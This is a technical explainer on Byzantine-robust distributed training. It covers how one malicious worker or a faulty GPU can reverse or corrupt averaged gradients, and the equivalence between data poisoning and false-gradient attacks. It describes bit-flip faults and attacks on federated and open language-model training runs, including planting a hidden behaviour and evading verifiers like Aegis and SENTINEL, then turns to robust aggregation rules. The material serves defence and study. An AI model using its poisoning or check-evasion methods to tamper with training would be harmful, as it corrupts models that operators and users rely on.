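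An attacker that takes part in every round does not need a single large step to do damage. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with an attacker that supplied 1% of the gradients in each round. The attacker knew the model's parameters but not the honest gradients, which it estimated from separate data. Without an attack, training with Adam reached 67% accuracy. Under attack, neither Adam nor SGD did better than about 10%, the level of random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes.

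In DiLoCo, each worker runs AdamW before the averaging. This doesn't limit a malicious worker, which can skip AdamW and submit any pseudo-gradient.

### Sign updates and majority votes

A sign update uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves the parameter by exactly η. If the server takes the sign of the average, the attack on the five-worker example still succeeds, because both entries of the average, (−1, −2), have the wrong sign.

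With a majority vote, each worker sends only a plus or a minus for each parameter, and the server uses the more common sign. In the example, the four honest workers outvote the fifth on both parameters. Voting replaces averaging, and it limits both the size of the step and one worker's influence on its direction. With an odd number of workers, one bad vote changes the result only if the honest votes are tied.

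Ties are common in small groups with noisy gradients. Suppose the noise in a parameter's gradient is normally distributed, with a standard deviation ten times the true value. An honest worker then has the right sign 54% of the time. Four honest workers split two against two on about 37% of such parameters, and the fifth worker decides the outcome. With 1,000 honest workers, ties occur on about 0.1% of them.

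A majority vote on gradient signs discards the size of each gradient, which reflects how strongly a worker's data favour a change. If 99 workers have a gradient of 0.1 and one has −50, the mean is about −0.4, but the vote is 99 to 1 for a positive sign. The vote also limits a malicious worker only if each worker can add no more than +1 or −1. If the workers count signs by all-reduce, a malicious one can add −1,000 instead of −1, and nobody sees its contribution separately.

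### Muon and normalised steps

Muon is a newer optimiser for the weight matrices of neural networks. A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure those amounts. Muon orthogonalises the momentum matrix, which means setting all its singular values to approximately 1, then multiplies the result by the learning rate.

Orthogonalising the momentum matrix fixes the size of the step but does not protect its direction, since reversing the matrix reverses the result. If the two parameters in the example form a matrix with a single row, orthogonalising the bad average divides it by its length, which gives (−0.45, −0.89), the same as clipping to 1.

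Muon can also magnify a small disturbance. Suppose the honest momentum is a 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.1. Orthogonalising it gives entries of 1 and 1. If a bad worker changes the 0.1 to −0.1, the result is 1 and −1, so half of the update has reversed. In plain gradient descent, the same disturbance would change the step by only 7% of its length. A limit on each worker's vector may therefore protect Muon less than it protects plain gradient descent.

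Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, analyse a simpler method that divides the combined momentum v by its length, so that every step has length η. They show that the loss changes in one step by at most

−η·‖∇Q‖ + 2η·‖v − ∇Q‖

plus a term of order η². The bound guarantees progress only if the error in v is less than half as long as the true gradient. If (1, 2) is the true gradient and the attack sets v to (−1, −2), the error is twice as long as the gradient. Bolatov and colleagues therefore combine the workers' momentum vectors with a rule more resistant than the mean before they fix the length.

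*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) uses the same order for Muon, with resistant aggregation before orthogonalisation. In one of its controlled comparisons under attack, a resistant rule did substantially better than averaging, so Muon alone does not replace such a rule.

The table gives the first step in the five-worker example for each method, with η = 0.1. An honest step lowers both parameters.

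| Method | Acts on | Limits size | Limits one worker's effect on direction | Step under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | the average | no | no | (+0.1, +0.2) |
| Clipping after averaging, τ = 1 | the average | yes | no | (+0.045, +0.089) |
| Clipping before averaging, τ = 2.5 | each vector | yes | yes | (−0.058, −0.115) |
| Adam | the average | yes | no | (+0.1, +0.1) |
| Sign of the average | the average | yes | no | (+0.1, +0.1) |
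| Majority vote on signs | each worker's signs | yes | yes | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| Muon | the average | yes | no | (+0.045, +0.089) |

### Checks for infinite and undefined values

Training programs that use the float16 number format usually check gradients for infinity and NaN. Very small gradients round to zero in float16, so the program multiplies the loss by a large scale before computing gradients and divides the gradients by that scale afterwards. The scaling can push a gradient past 65,504, the largest float16 number, and make it overflow to infinity. If any gradient is infinite or NaN, the program skips the step and lowers the scale, typically by half.

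The check for infinities and NaNs keeps them out of the model, but a worker that sends one every round can stop training, because the program then skips every step.

The attack in the example passes the check because (−9, −18) and (−1, −2) are ordinary numbers. A check for unusually long averages would not catch it either, because the attacked average is the same length as the honest one.

Float16 can restrict the attack if the workers add up scaled gradients in that format. In the example, the second entries from five honest workers would sum to about 10, so the scale can be 4,096 but not 8,192. At 4,096, the bad entry of −18 becomes −73,728, which overflows. But the malicious worker can first send an infinity, which makes the program skip a step and halve the scale to 2,048. The entry then becomes −36,864, which fits. The bfloat16 format, common in language-model training, can hold values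 up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so it gives no comparable protection.

### A worker that can change only its data

Even if the operator can make sure that every worker runs the correct program, a malicious worker can still feed it false data. In linear regression, this lets the worker produce any gradient it chooses. The loss on an example with input q and answer a is ½(x·q − a)², so the gradient is (x·q − a)·q. To produce a vector b, the worker sets q = b and a = x·b − 1. The term in brackets then equals 1, so the gradient equals b. One invented example with input (−9, −18) is enough to reverse the average.

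That trick needs a new example whenever x changes. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved a related result for false data that stay fixed throughout training. In their setting, each participant i trains its own model θ_i, and a penalty such as λ‖ρ − θ_i‖² ties it to a global model ρ. Each participant sends the gradient of its penalty with respect to ρ. The theorem says that one participant can make ρ converge to a chosen target by sending false gradients if and only if it can bring the trained ρ as close as it likes to that target with false data. It makes four main assumptions:

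- Every participant's loss is convex.
- The learning rate is constant.
- The false gradients settle down to a fixed vector, which excludes attacks that keep changing.
- A participant that supplies enough data generated by some model ends up, with high probability, with a local model close to that one, whatever data the others supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC* learning and prove it for linear and logistic regression.

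The proof turns the false gradients into a false local model, and the false model into data. For example, let λ be 1 and suppose four honest participants have so much data that their one-parameter models stay at 3. A fifth wants the global model ρ to be 10. When ρ is 10, each honest participant sends 2·(10 − 3) = 14, so the fifth has to send −56 to cancel these. It would send that if its local model were 38, since 2·(10 − 38) = −56. It therefore generates data from a model with parameter 38, and with enough data its local model ends up near 38. The global model then settles near (4·3 + 38)/5 = 10.

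The theorem does not limit how much data the attack takes. For linear regression with the squared penalty, one example is enough, but its input grows in proportion to the number of participants and its answer grows with the square of that number, so a basic outlier check could catch it. The attacker could instead spread the effect over many examples with inputs of ordinary size, but the number of examples needed would also grow with the square of the number of participants.

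Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested a false-gradient attack on MNIST against ten honest participants with 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the model to label every digit as the next one up. The attack succeeded with the squared penalty but failed with the unsquared penalty λ‖ρ − θ_i‖, which works much like clipping before averaging because its gradient is never longer than λ. A version of the attack that used only false data, in the form of 2,000 invented examples, also succeeded with the squared penalty.

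Deep networks generally do not meet the fourth condition. Swapping two neurons changes the list of parameters but not what the network computes, so data cannot determine a unique set of parameters. The theorem can still apply if training changes only the last layer.

Bouaziz and colleagues tested data attacks on whole networks. In each round, they altered images until the resulting gradient resembled a chosen malicious one. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network, so there are many gradients that no altered image can produce. With 1% altered images and plain SGD, three of four runs still diverged.

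Adam withstood the data attacks much better than false gradients. With 1% false images, its best accuracy was about 66%, compared with 67% without an attack. With 20% false images, its best accuracy was 61–63%, and reaching that took 17 to 34 passes through the data instead of four. The attacker also had unusual access, since it saw the current parameters and replaced its images in every round.

### Why false gradients can do more harm on new data

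Boudou and colleagues point out that the 2022 equivalence covers only plain averaging. They find that Byzantine workers can harm performance on new data strictly more than data poisoning can under a resistant rule that averages the n − f vectors that agree most closely.

For example, suppose there are three workers, every real example has a gradient between −1 and 1, and the rule averages the two closest submissions. The two honest workers send 1 and −1. A third worker with false data can send at most 1, which makes the average 1, but a Byzantine worker can send 2. Since 2 is closer to 1 than −1 is, the rule averages 1 and 2 and gets 1.5.

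The Byzantine worker can also react to the honest workers' gradients. If changing one training example lowers the first worker's gradient slightly below 1, the Byzantine worker can send an enormous number instead. The rule discards that number and averages the honest gradients, which almost cancel. Changing a single training example can therefore determine whether the model moves by 1.5η per round or hardly at all, and this sensitivity can make the model much worse on new data. A worker that has to commit to its data before training cannot switch in this way.

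The proof applies only when at least one third of the workers are bad. For smaller shares, Boudou and colleagues have only a numerical test. It used 15 workers, of which one to seven were bad, and Byzantine workers did more harm than false data in every case. The test used an artificial problem with one parameter, so it is weak evidence about one bad worker in a large run. It is still not known whether the two kinds of harm differ by only a constant factor when fewer than one third of the workers are bad.

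### When the mean withstands false labels

A worker that can change only the labels of its data has even less power. In softmax regression, a simple classifier, the gradient on one example is the outer product of the input q and the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, so its norm is at most √2·‖q‖ whatever the label. If the inputs have a maximum norm, this limits the worker in the same way as clipping gradients before averaging.

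The effect on the mean is easy to bound. Let h be the mean honest gradient, p the mean gradient of the workers with false labels, and δ their share of all workers. The overall mean is (1 − δ)·h + δ·p, so

F − h = δ·(p − h)

If every poisoned gradient is within a distance A of h, the mean is within δ·A of h. With one bad worker in ten, this bound is a tenth of A.

A resistant rule can do worse than averaging when honest workers have very different data, because it may discard honest gradients as outliers. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that, when the data differ enough, the mean's error under false labels is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

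Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extend the analysis to workers that have no server and combine models only with their neighbours. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest gradient and h, and assume that A is of the same order. The weighted mean then has a squared error of order δ²ξ². The best rule in a broad class of resistant rules has a squared error of order δ_max²ξ², where δ_max is the largest share of bad workers in any honest worker's neighbourhood. If one worker in ten is bad but a third of some neighbourhood is bad, the resistant rule's squared error is about 11 times as large, ignoring constant factors.

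The experiment used ten workers, each with MNIST images of a single digit. One worker replaced every label b with 9 − b. The weighted mean stayed accurate on both networks tested, while five resistant rules fell well behind on the network where the bad worker made up a third of some neighbourhoods. The weighted mean's advantage depended on how much the workers' data differed. On the other network, all the methods did well when the images were divided at random, and two resistant rules did best when the workers' data differed moderately.

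The random-split result is hard to reconcile with the test by Yin and colleagues, in which flipped labels on two of 40 machines considerably lowered the accuracy of averaged logistic regression. The experiments used different training set-ups, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The favourable bounds also require the bad worker to send the gradient it computed. If it can multiply that gradient by any number before sending it, both A and the mean's error are unbounded.

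## Who could be the one bad worker

The proof assumes a worker that sends a wrong vector. How one could get into a real run depends mainly on who controls the machines. A company that trains on its own hardware mostly has to worry about broken chips, but a service that trains on people's phones, or a project that accepts computers over the internet, takes vectors directly from strangers.

### Faulty chips in company data centres

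In a company's data centre, every worker runs the company's own software. To send a malicious vector, an attacker would have to break in or already work for the company, and may then have easier options, such as altering the training data, the code or a saved copy of the model. Tampering with gradients mainly suits an attacker who controls a few machines and nothing else.

The bad worker could be a machine with a hardware fault, with no attacker involved. Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error signal. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei et al., 2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

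Those figures leave out corruption that nobody noticed. ByteDance looked for it by running a detection system called Aegis on training jobs that used 35 million GPU-hours in total. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* that Aegis found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as a loss of NaN.

That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every five days on 16,384 GPUs, the number Meta used. Meta's count comes to one every nine days. The companies counted in different ways and may have used different chips, so only the order of magnitude is comparable. At either rate, a run of this size is likely to have several corrupted computations, most with no outward sign.

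Testing chips beforehand does not catch every defective one. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of them. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults, and about 40% appeared roughly a year after deployment. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) adds that heavy training loads can bring out defects that factory tests miss.

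The faults are also hard to reproduce. In one case, ByteDance's engineers saw the loss jump and restarted training from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in six of ten runs, at different steps. When engineers replayed the computation that had raised an alarm, some defective GPUs got it wrong every time and others about once in 100 million attempts.

Aegis checks computations during training. One of its methods uses the fact that the row sums of a matrix product are cheap to predict. To check C = A·B, add up each row of B and multiply A by the resulting column. The result should equal the row sums of C. For example:

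- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The row sums of B are 11 and 15, so the row sums of C should be 1·11 + 2·15 = 41 and 3·11 + 4·15 = 93.
- The correct C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which do sum to 41 and 93.
- If a fault turns the 22 into 38, the first row sums to 57 and the check fails.

For N×N matrices, the check takes about N² multiplications, compared with N³ for the product itself. Rounding errors in bfloat16 can hide a small fault, so Aegis adds up the more precise float32 values the chip holds before rounding. When a sum looks wrong, Aegis repeats part of the computation while the GPU would otherwise be idle and compares the results bit by bit.

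Aegis's other method adds even less overhead. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recompute them later. Aegis compares the two versions, which should be identical, and found 12 of the 18 incidents this way. In production, the whole system slowed training by 0.86%. Lei and colleagues know of one faulty GPU that Aegis missed and acknowledge there may be others.

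### What fifteen faulty nodes did to training

To measure how much harm a faulty chip does, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 nodes (servers with several AI chips each) that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. They paired each with a healthy node and trained the same model on both, with the same data and in an exactly reproducible order, so any difference had to come from the fault.

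They measured the damage at three levels. They measured the errors in each part of a layer by overwriting the faulty node's results with the healthy node's after every part, so errors could not build up. They measured the error in a whole gradient by copying the healthy node's parameters to the faulty node after every step. Finally, they let the faulty nodes train without correction.

At the first level, the nodes differed widely. Three made no errors in this test, while on the worst, 2.9% of the attention layers' output values were wrong. On one node, the wrong values in a single computation were off by an average of about 10¹³ times the correct value. But this measure can exaggerate the harm. If the correct value is 10⁻¹⁵ and the chip returns 0.01, the error is 10¹³ times the correct value but may hardly matter.

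The gradients were much less affected. The worst node's gradient was off by 5.1% of the true gradient's length in its worst step, and the typical node's worst error was under 1%. If the worst node were one of eight workers, its error would shift the average by about 0.6% of that length. With 128 workers, the shift would be about 0.04%. Reversing the update with 128 workers takes a vector 255 times as long as the honest mean, so these faults were far from the worst case that the lemma allows.

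Small errors still changed the finished model. When the faulty nodes trained from scratch without correction, their loss curves looked the same as the healthy node's, but their parameters drifted steadily away from its parameters. One node made no errors for 450 steps and then drifted about as fast as the others. Because the nodes' error rates had little effect on how fast they drifted, Ma and colleagues conclude that a fault mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss then makes the paths diverge.

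Faulty hardware can change the path training takes without making the final model worse. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on six question-answering tasks. Most of the models trained on faulty nodes were about as accurate as the one trained on the healthy node, and they disagreed with its answers no more often than a model trained on healthy hardware with the examples in a different order.

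On one task, though, the loss jumped on three faulty nodes. Two recovered and finished with about 90% accuracy, like the healthy node. On the third, the jump came near the end of training, and the finished model got every test question wrong. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* also used real faulty hardware and found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

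These experiments are limited evidence about large runs for two reasons. Each model trained entirely on one faulty node, so no healthy workers diluted the errors. The measurements also slowed the chips, which made the faults rarer.

### What one flipped bit can do

A single wrong bit can be enough to produce the extreme vector that the lemma describes. Gradients often use the bfloat16 format, which has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent E and seven for a fraction. The number it represents is

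±(1 + fraction) × 2^(E − 127)

A gradient entry of 10⁻⁶ is about 1.05 × 2⁻²⁰, so its exponent field E is 107, or 01101011 in binary. If the first of these bits flips, E becomes 11101011, or 235, which multiplies the entry by 2¹²⁸ to give 1.05 × 2¹⁰⁸, about 3.4 × 10³².

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. If the exponent bits are numbered from 0 on the right to 7 on the left, flipping bit j multiplies the value by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by that factor if the bit was 1, provided the result is finite. The top bit is 0 in every number smaller than 1, so flipping it always enlarges an ordinary small gradient.

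Now suppose 16,000 workers should all send 10⁻⁶ for this entry, and a bit flips on one of them.

| Flipped bit | Value the worker sends | Average over 16,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| exponent bit 7 | 3.4 × 10³² | 2.1 × 10²⁸ |
| exponent bit 6 | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶ | almost 10⁻⁶ |
| exponent bit 4 | 0.065 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| exponent bit 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ |
| sign | −10⁻⁶ | almost 10⁻⁶ |

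Only two of the 16 possible bit flips, in exponent bits 7 and 4, change the average much. But the worse of the two leaves the average near 10²⁸, an error so large that averaging over even 16,000 workers does not make it harmless.

Clipping the average usually prevents a disaster here. To find the gradient's length, the program squares its entries. The square of 2.1 × 10²⁸ is about 4.5 × 10⁵⁶, far above the largest float32 number, 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the computed length may overflow to infinity. If it does, as Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) describe in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, the clipping factor, which is the clipping limit divided by the length, becomes zero. Multiplying the gradient by this factor sets every entry to zero, so the optimiser moves on old momentum alone. The model survives, but the step's work is lost on all 16,000 workers.

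Without clipping, the damage in the experiments was permanent. Adam's running average of squared gradients became infinite for some parameters. Dividing by infinity gives zero, and an infinite average never decays, so those parameters stopped updating.

Real faults can do more than flip one bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates and found that faults can flip several bits at once. Lei and colleagues repeated one faulty matrix multiplication 920,000 times. Where the correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, the GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. They also found one single-bit flip, in memory whose error correction should have caught it.

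### Injecting faults on purpose

Real faults are too rare and irregular for controlled experiments, so researchers also inject artificial ones. Altenbernd and colleagues trained language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on one GPU and flipped chosen bits in the inputs to its matrix multiplications. They first tested every bit position, and only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect, as expected from the table above.

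Faults mattered most in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. There, single flips raised the gradient's length from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and sometimes to infinity. In the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, most flips had little lasting effect on the loss.

In the longest experiments, which ran for 10,000 steps, a fault occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. The final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 in the smallest model and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the largest. Each fault set training back by an average of 30 to 40 steps. Faults are far rarer in real runs, so these results show what a fault can do but don't measure the harm to a typical run. Repeating a step whenever the optimiser's update suddenly changed in size brought the loss back to normal, and detecting these changes slowed training by about 1%.

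Xia and colleagues tested which faults do lasting harm by flipping four random bits in each of 100,000 values on one of the parallel workers, in 1% of the steps, while training small language models. Faults in most parts of the forward pass made the loss jump, but the effect faded. Faults in the queries and keys, the vectors that determine which earlier words the model attends to, barely changed the loss at first but did the most damage by the end. An operator who watches only for jumps in the loss would miss some of the worst faults.

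One of their remedies, which follows from the rule for exponent bits, is to scale the loss by 2¹⁵, as float16 training does. In the example above, this raises E from 107 to 122, or 01111010. Bit 4 is now 1, so flipping it shrinks the entry instead of making it 65,536 times as large. The top bit is still 0, however, so scaling doesn't protect against the worst flip.

### What hardware faults show about sabotage

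A faulty chip in one machine can send a wrong gradient into the average of a large production run without anyone noticing. ByteDance's 15 silent incidents are better evidence of this than any laboratory attack, because nobody staged them. According to Zheng and colleagues, engineers in such cases often spend days or weeks searching for a software bug before they suspect the hardware.

Faults are accidental, and the vectors they produce are not chosen to cancel the honest gradients, so they provide little evidence of how easily someone could plant a behaviour. The rate of faults is also no evidence of how often insiders or intruders tamper with training.

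Defences against faults also only partly protect against an attacker. Aegis's sensors run as part of the training program, so an attacker who controls a worker's software could switch them off or send a false vector after the checks have passed. A check on a different machine is harder to evade. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a spare worker that repeats one other worker's computation at each step and compares the gradients.

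Random checks by a spare worker would suit a broken chip, which keeps making errors. With 128 workers and one check per step, the spare would check each one about once every 128 steps, so an attacker that sends a single false vector has a 127 in 128 chance of avoiding the check. An operator could still find the culprit later by recording a fingerprint of every vector and recomputing the suspicious step, as long as training is exactly reproducible. Zheng and colleagues report that making training exactly reproducible changed the time per step by less than 0.01%.

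### Phones in federated learning

A federated service that trains on phones cannot vet their owners. Anyone can buy a phone, alter its software and submit any vector. With millions of participants, the operator has to assume that some are malicious. Experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in 2018 showed that a single participant can replace the shared model if the server places no limits on the updates it accepts.

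Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) replied in *Back to the Drawing Board* that realistic attackers are too few and too constrained to do much harm. To see why numbers matter, suppose a service has 10 million phones and picks 100 at random in each of 10,000 rounds. That makes a million selections, so an attacker with one phone has about a 10% chance of taking part even once. An attacker with 0.01% of the phones would take part about 100 times. The 2018 attack reached 50% accuracy on its word task with the same share, which was about eight participants. In this service it would be 1,000 phones, and controlling that many would take widespread malware or a large set of fake devices.

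The harm one participant can do depends partly on what the server lets it submit. If the server clips every submission to the same maximum length, one participant among 100 can shift that round's average by at most 2% of that length. The attacker then needs many rounds to change the model much, and honest updates may partly undo those changes.

The reply is more convincing for sabotage than for planted behaviours. To keep a model from converging, an attacker has to return repeatedly, which takes many phones. If a service doesn't limit the length of submissions, being picked once late in training may be enough to plant a behaviour, and an attacker can wait for that. Secure aggregation makes such a limit harder to enforce. Which side is right therefore depends largely on how cheaply someone can enrol devices in a given service and whether its server limits the length of each submission.

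### Open training runs

Some projects train language models on computers that anyone can connect over the internet. Contributors own the hardware and can change the software, so the usual threat model fits these projects better than it fits a company's data centre. These projects also have far fewer participants than training across users' phones does, so each participant has a larger share of the average.

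*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the training of a model with 72 billion parameters in this way. Each contributor trains for a while and submits a pseudo-gradient, as in DiLoCo. The project then applies a system called Gauntlet, in which a machine called the validator decides whose contributions enter the average:

1. It runs quick checks on every contributor, for example that it is online and has the current model.
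2. It applies some of the contributions to the model, one at a time, and measures how much each lowers the loss on a small batch of text.
3. It compares that improvement on text the contributor was supposed to train on and on other text. If the other text improves more, the contributor gets a negative score, because it probably did not do the assigned work.
4. It combines these results with the contributor's past ranking and picks the highest scorers.

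The project also scales the accepted pseudo-gradients relative to their median length, so that none can dominate by being long. In the five-worker example, this would shrink the bad vector from (−9, −18) to about (−1, −2). The average would then be about (0.6, 1.2), which points the right way and is 60% as long as the honest average. The loss test should also exclude the bad vector, since it points in a direction that makes the model worse.

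An earlier run shows how much these checks depend on reputation. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds in a run open to anyone. Each round averaged the contributions of the 15 top-scoring participants, but the validators could test only five participants per round, so at least ten of the 15 contributions entered the average without a loss test in that round.

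A patient attacker could therefore behave well until it has a high score and then submit something harmful. If the validators picked at random among the 15, the attacker would have up to a two-thirds chance of avoiding the loss test in that round. Scaling by the median length would limit the harm, since the attacker would supply only one of the 15 vectors, and that vector would have an ordinary length.

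A planted behaviour is harder to catch than sabotage. The loss test uses ordinary training text, so a contribution could pass if it lowers the loss on that text while also teaching the model a false answer to a rare phrase. The attacker could not send one very large update, so it would probably have to stay among the top scorers for many rounds to build up the behaviour.

The 2025 paper also tested the scoring system in controlled simulations, checking whether it gives higher ratings to participants who train on more data and lower ratings to those whose models have fallen out of sync. Both checks matter because some participants will try to earn rewards without doing the work. But neither tests the system against someone who wants to damage the model.

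### When strangers hold different layers

In the runs above, each contributor needs enough hardware to hold a whole copy of the model. With pipeline parallelism, each contributor holds only a few layers and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the contributor holding the next layers. In the backward pass, contributors send the gradients with respect to those activations in the opposite direction.

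A malicious contributor can submit a false gradient for its own layers, in which case the lemma applies as usual. It can also pass on false activations that spoil the honest contributors' gradients for other layers. In that second case, someone comparing the contributors' gradients could blame an honest contributor.

*SENTINEL* (2026), by Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis Research, addresses the false activations and gradients passed between layers. It places trusted machines, called verifiers, between successive groups of layers. Each verifier keeps a running average of what the workers before it have sent and uses four distance measures to compare every new message with that average. A message that exceeds a threshold counts as a violation, and the thresholds adapt to the recent spread of distances. A verifier bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if a message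 exceeds the threshold a hundredfold. It removes one violation from a worker's record after 100 steps of normal behavior.

The main tests used a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on 128 workers, with eight workers for each of 16 groups of layers. Two of every eight workers were malicious, and a quarter of the attackers were active at a time.

| What the attackers sent | Final loss without verifiers | Final loss with verifiers | Attackers caught |
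|---|---|---|---|
| honest messages | 3.82 | 3.82 | – |
| zeros as activations | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| random numbers as gradients | 9.60 | 3.82 | 100% |
| gradients with all signs reversed | 3.89 | 3.89 | none |
| gradients with 1% of signs reversed | 3.98 | 3.99 | none |

The verifiers stopped every attack in the table that would have wrecked the model and missed the two that did less harm. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a matching result that, under their assumptions, an attacker that stays below a fixed threshold can at most make training settle short of its goal by a distance proportional to the threshold.

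The missed attacks still harmed the model. A loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability about 16% lower, on a geometric average. The verifiers probably missed reversed gradients because honest gradients vary around a mean close to zero. If the running average is 0.01 and an honest entry is 1, reversing the entry to −1 changes its distance from the average only from 0.99 to 1.01.

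Detection was also less reliable in some larger tests. With a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 workers, the verifiers caught 69% of the attackers, and the final loss was 0.05 higher than without an attack. In one test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, more than half of the workers the verifiers flagged were honest, and an open project that wrongly bans contributors loses their computing power.

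The method assumes conditions that the operator of an open run would have to arrange. The operator must provide the verifiers, make sure that honest workers hold the first and last layers, and start with a period of only honest workers, which lasted 1,000 steps in the tests. Every group of layers also needs an honest majority. This is certain in groups of three or more if there is only one bad worker, but with many it depends on how the operator assigns workers to groups. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a bound for random assignment. For 16 groups of 100 workers each, it guarantees an honest majority in every group with 95% probability if at most 528 of the 1,600 workers are malicious. For groups of eight, as in the main tests, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything at that level of confidence.

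SENTINEL does not check how contributors who hold the same layers average their gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave this to aggregation rules that replace the mean. They tested two such rules, Krum and Bulyan, alongside the verifiers and saw no significant effect on training. However, those tests covered attacks on the messages between layers, not attacks on the average.

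## Aggregation rules that one worker cannot move arbitrarily, and what they cost

A server that receives each worker's vector separately can replace the mean with a rule that limits how far any one vector can move the result. These rules differ in how tight the limit is, and each is less precise, slower or less private than plain averaging.

### What a rule has to guarantee

Blanchard and colleagues assume that the honest vectors are independent random draws of the same gradient estimate G, whose expected value is the true gradient g. They call a rule F (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α of less than 90 degrees, if it meets two conditions whatever the f Byzantine workers send. The first is

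⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)·‖g‖² > 0

The angle brackets denote the inner product, and E[F] is the rule's result averaged over the honest workers' random data. If the inner product is positive, small steps lower the loss on average. A rule meets the condition if E[F] stays within a distance r of g, where r is less than the length of g. The inner product equals ‖g‖² + ⟨E[F] − g, g⟩, and the second term is at least −r·‖g‖. Setting sin α = r/‖g‖ gives the formula.

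The second condition limits how widely F varies. For k = 2, 3 and 4, the expected value of ‖F‖^k must stay below a fixed combination of products of the form E‖G‖^(k₁)·E‖G‖^(k₂)·…, with exponents that add up to k. Without this condition, a rule's output could point in the right direction on average but occasionally be large enough to ruin the model.

### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each entry separately. In the five-worker example, the first entries in order are −9, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1.2, and the second entries are −18, 1.8, 2, 2 and 2.2. The median is (1, 2), the same as the mean of the honest workers' gradients.

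A trimmed mean that allows for one bad worker drops the lowest and highest values of each entry and averages the other three. This gives (0.8 + 1 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.93 and (1.8 + 2 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.93, which are slightly low because the rule also dropped the highest honest values. If the fifth worker sends huge positive numbers instead, the result is about (1.07, 2.07). No vector it sends can push the first entry outside the range from about 0.93 to 1.07, or the second outside the range from about 1.93 to 2.07.

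The geometric median is the point v with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, Σ‖v − V_i‖. Each vector pulls on this point with a force of 1, however far away it is. At (1, 2), the pulls from (1.2, 1.8) and (0.8, 2.2) cancel. The bad vector also pulls with a force of 1, but the two vectors at (1, 2) can hold the point there against a force of up to 2. The geometric median is therefore (1, 2), wherever the bad vector lies. It generally has no simple formula, so servers approximate it step by step.

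### Krum and MultiKrum

Krum returns one of the submitted vectors:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
2. It gives each vector a score, the sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
3. It returns the vector with the lowest score.

With five workers and f = 1, two neighbours count.

| Worker | Vector | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
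|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 0 and 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Second | (1.2, 1.8) | 0.08 and 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Third | (0.8, 2.2) | 0.08 and 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Fourth | (1, 2) | 0 and 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Fifth | (−9, −18) | 496.08 and 500 | 996.08 |

The first and fourth workers tie, so Krum takes the one with the lower number and returns (1, 2).

Counting only the distances to a vector's nearest neighbours stops bad workers from helping one another. If the rule counted every distance, one bad worker could send a remote vector that drags the mean of all the vectors far away, and a second could submit that mean. The rule would pick the second worker's vector, because the mean has the smallest total squared distance to all the vectors.

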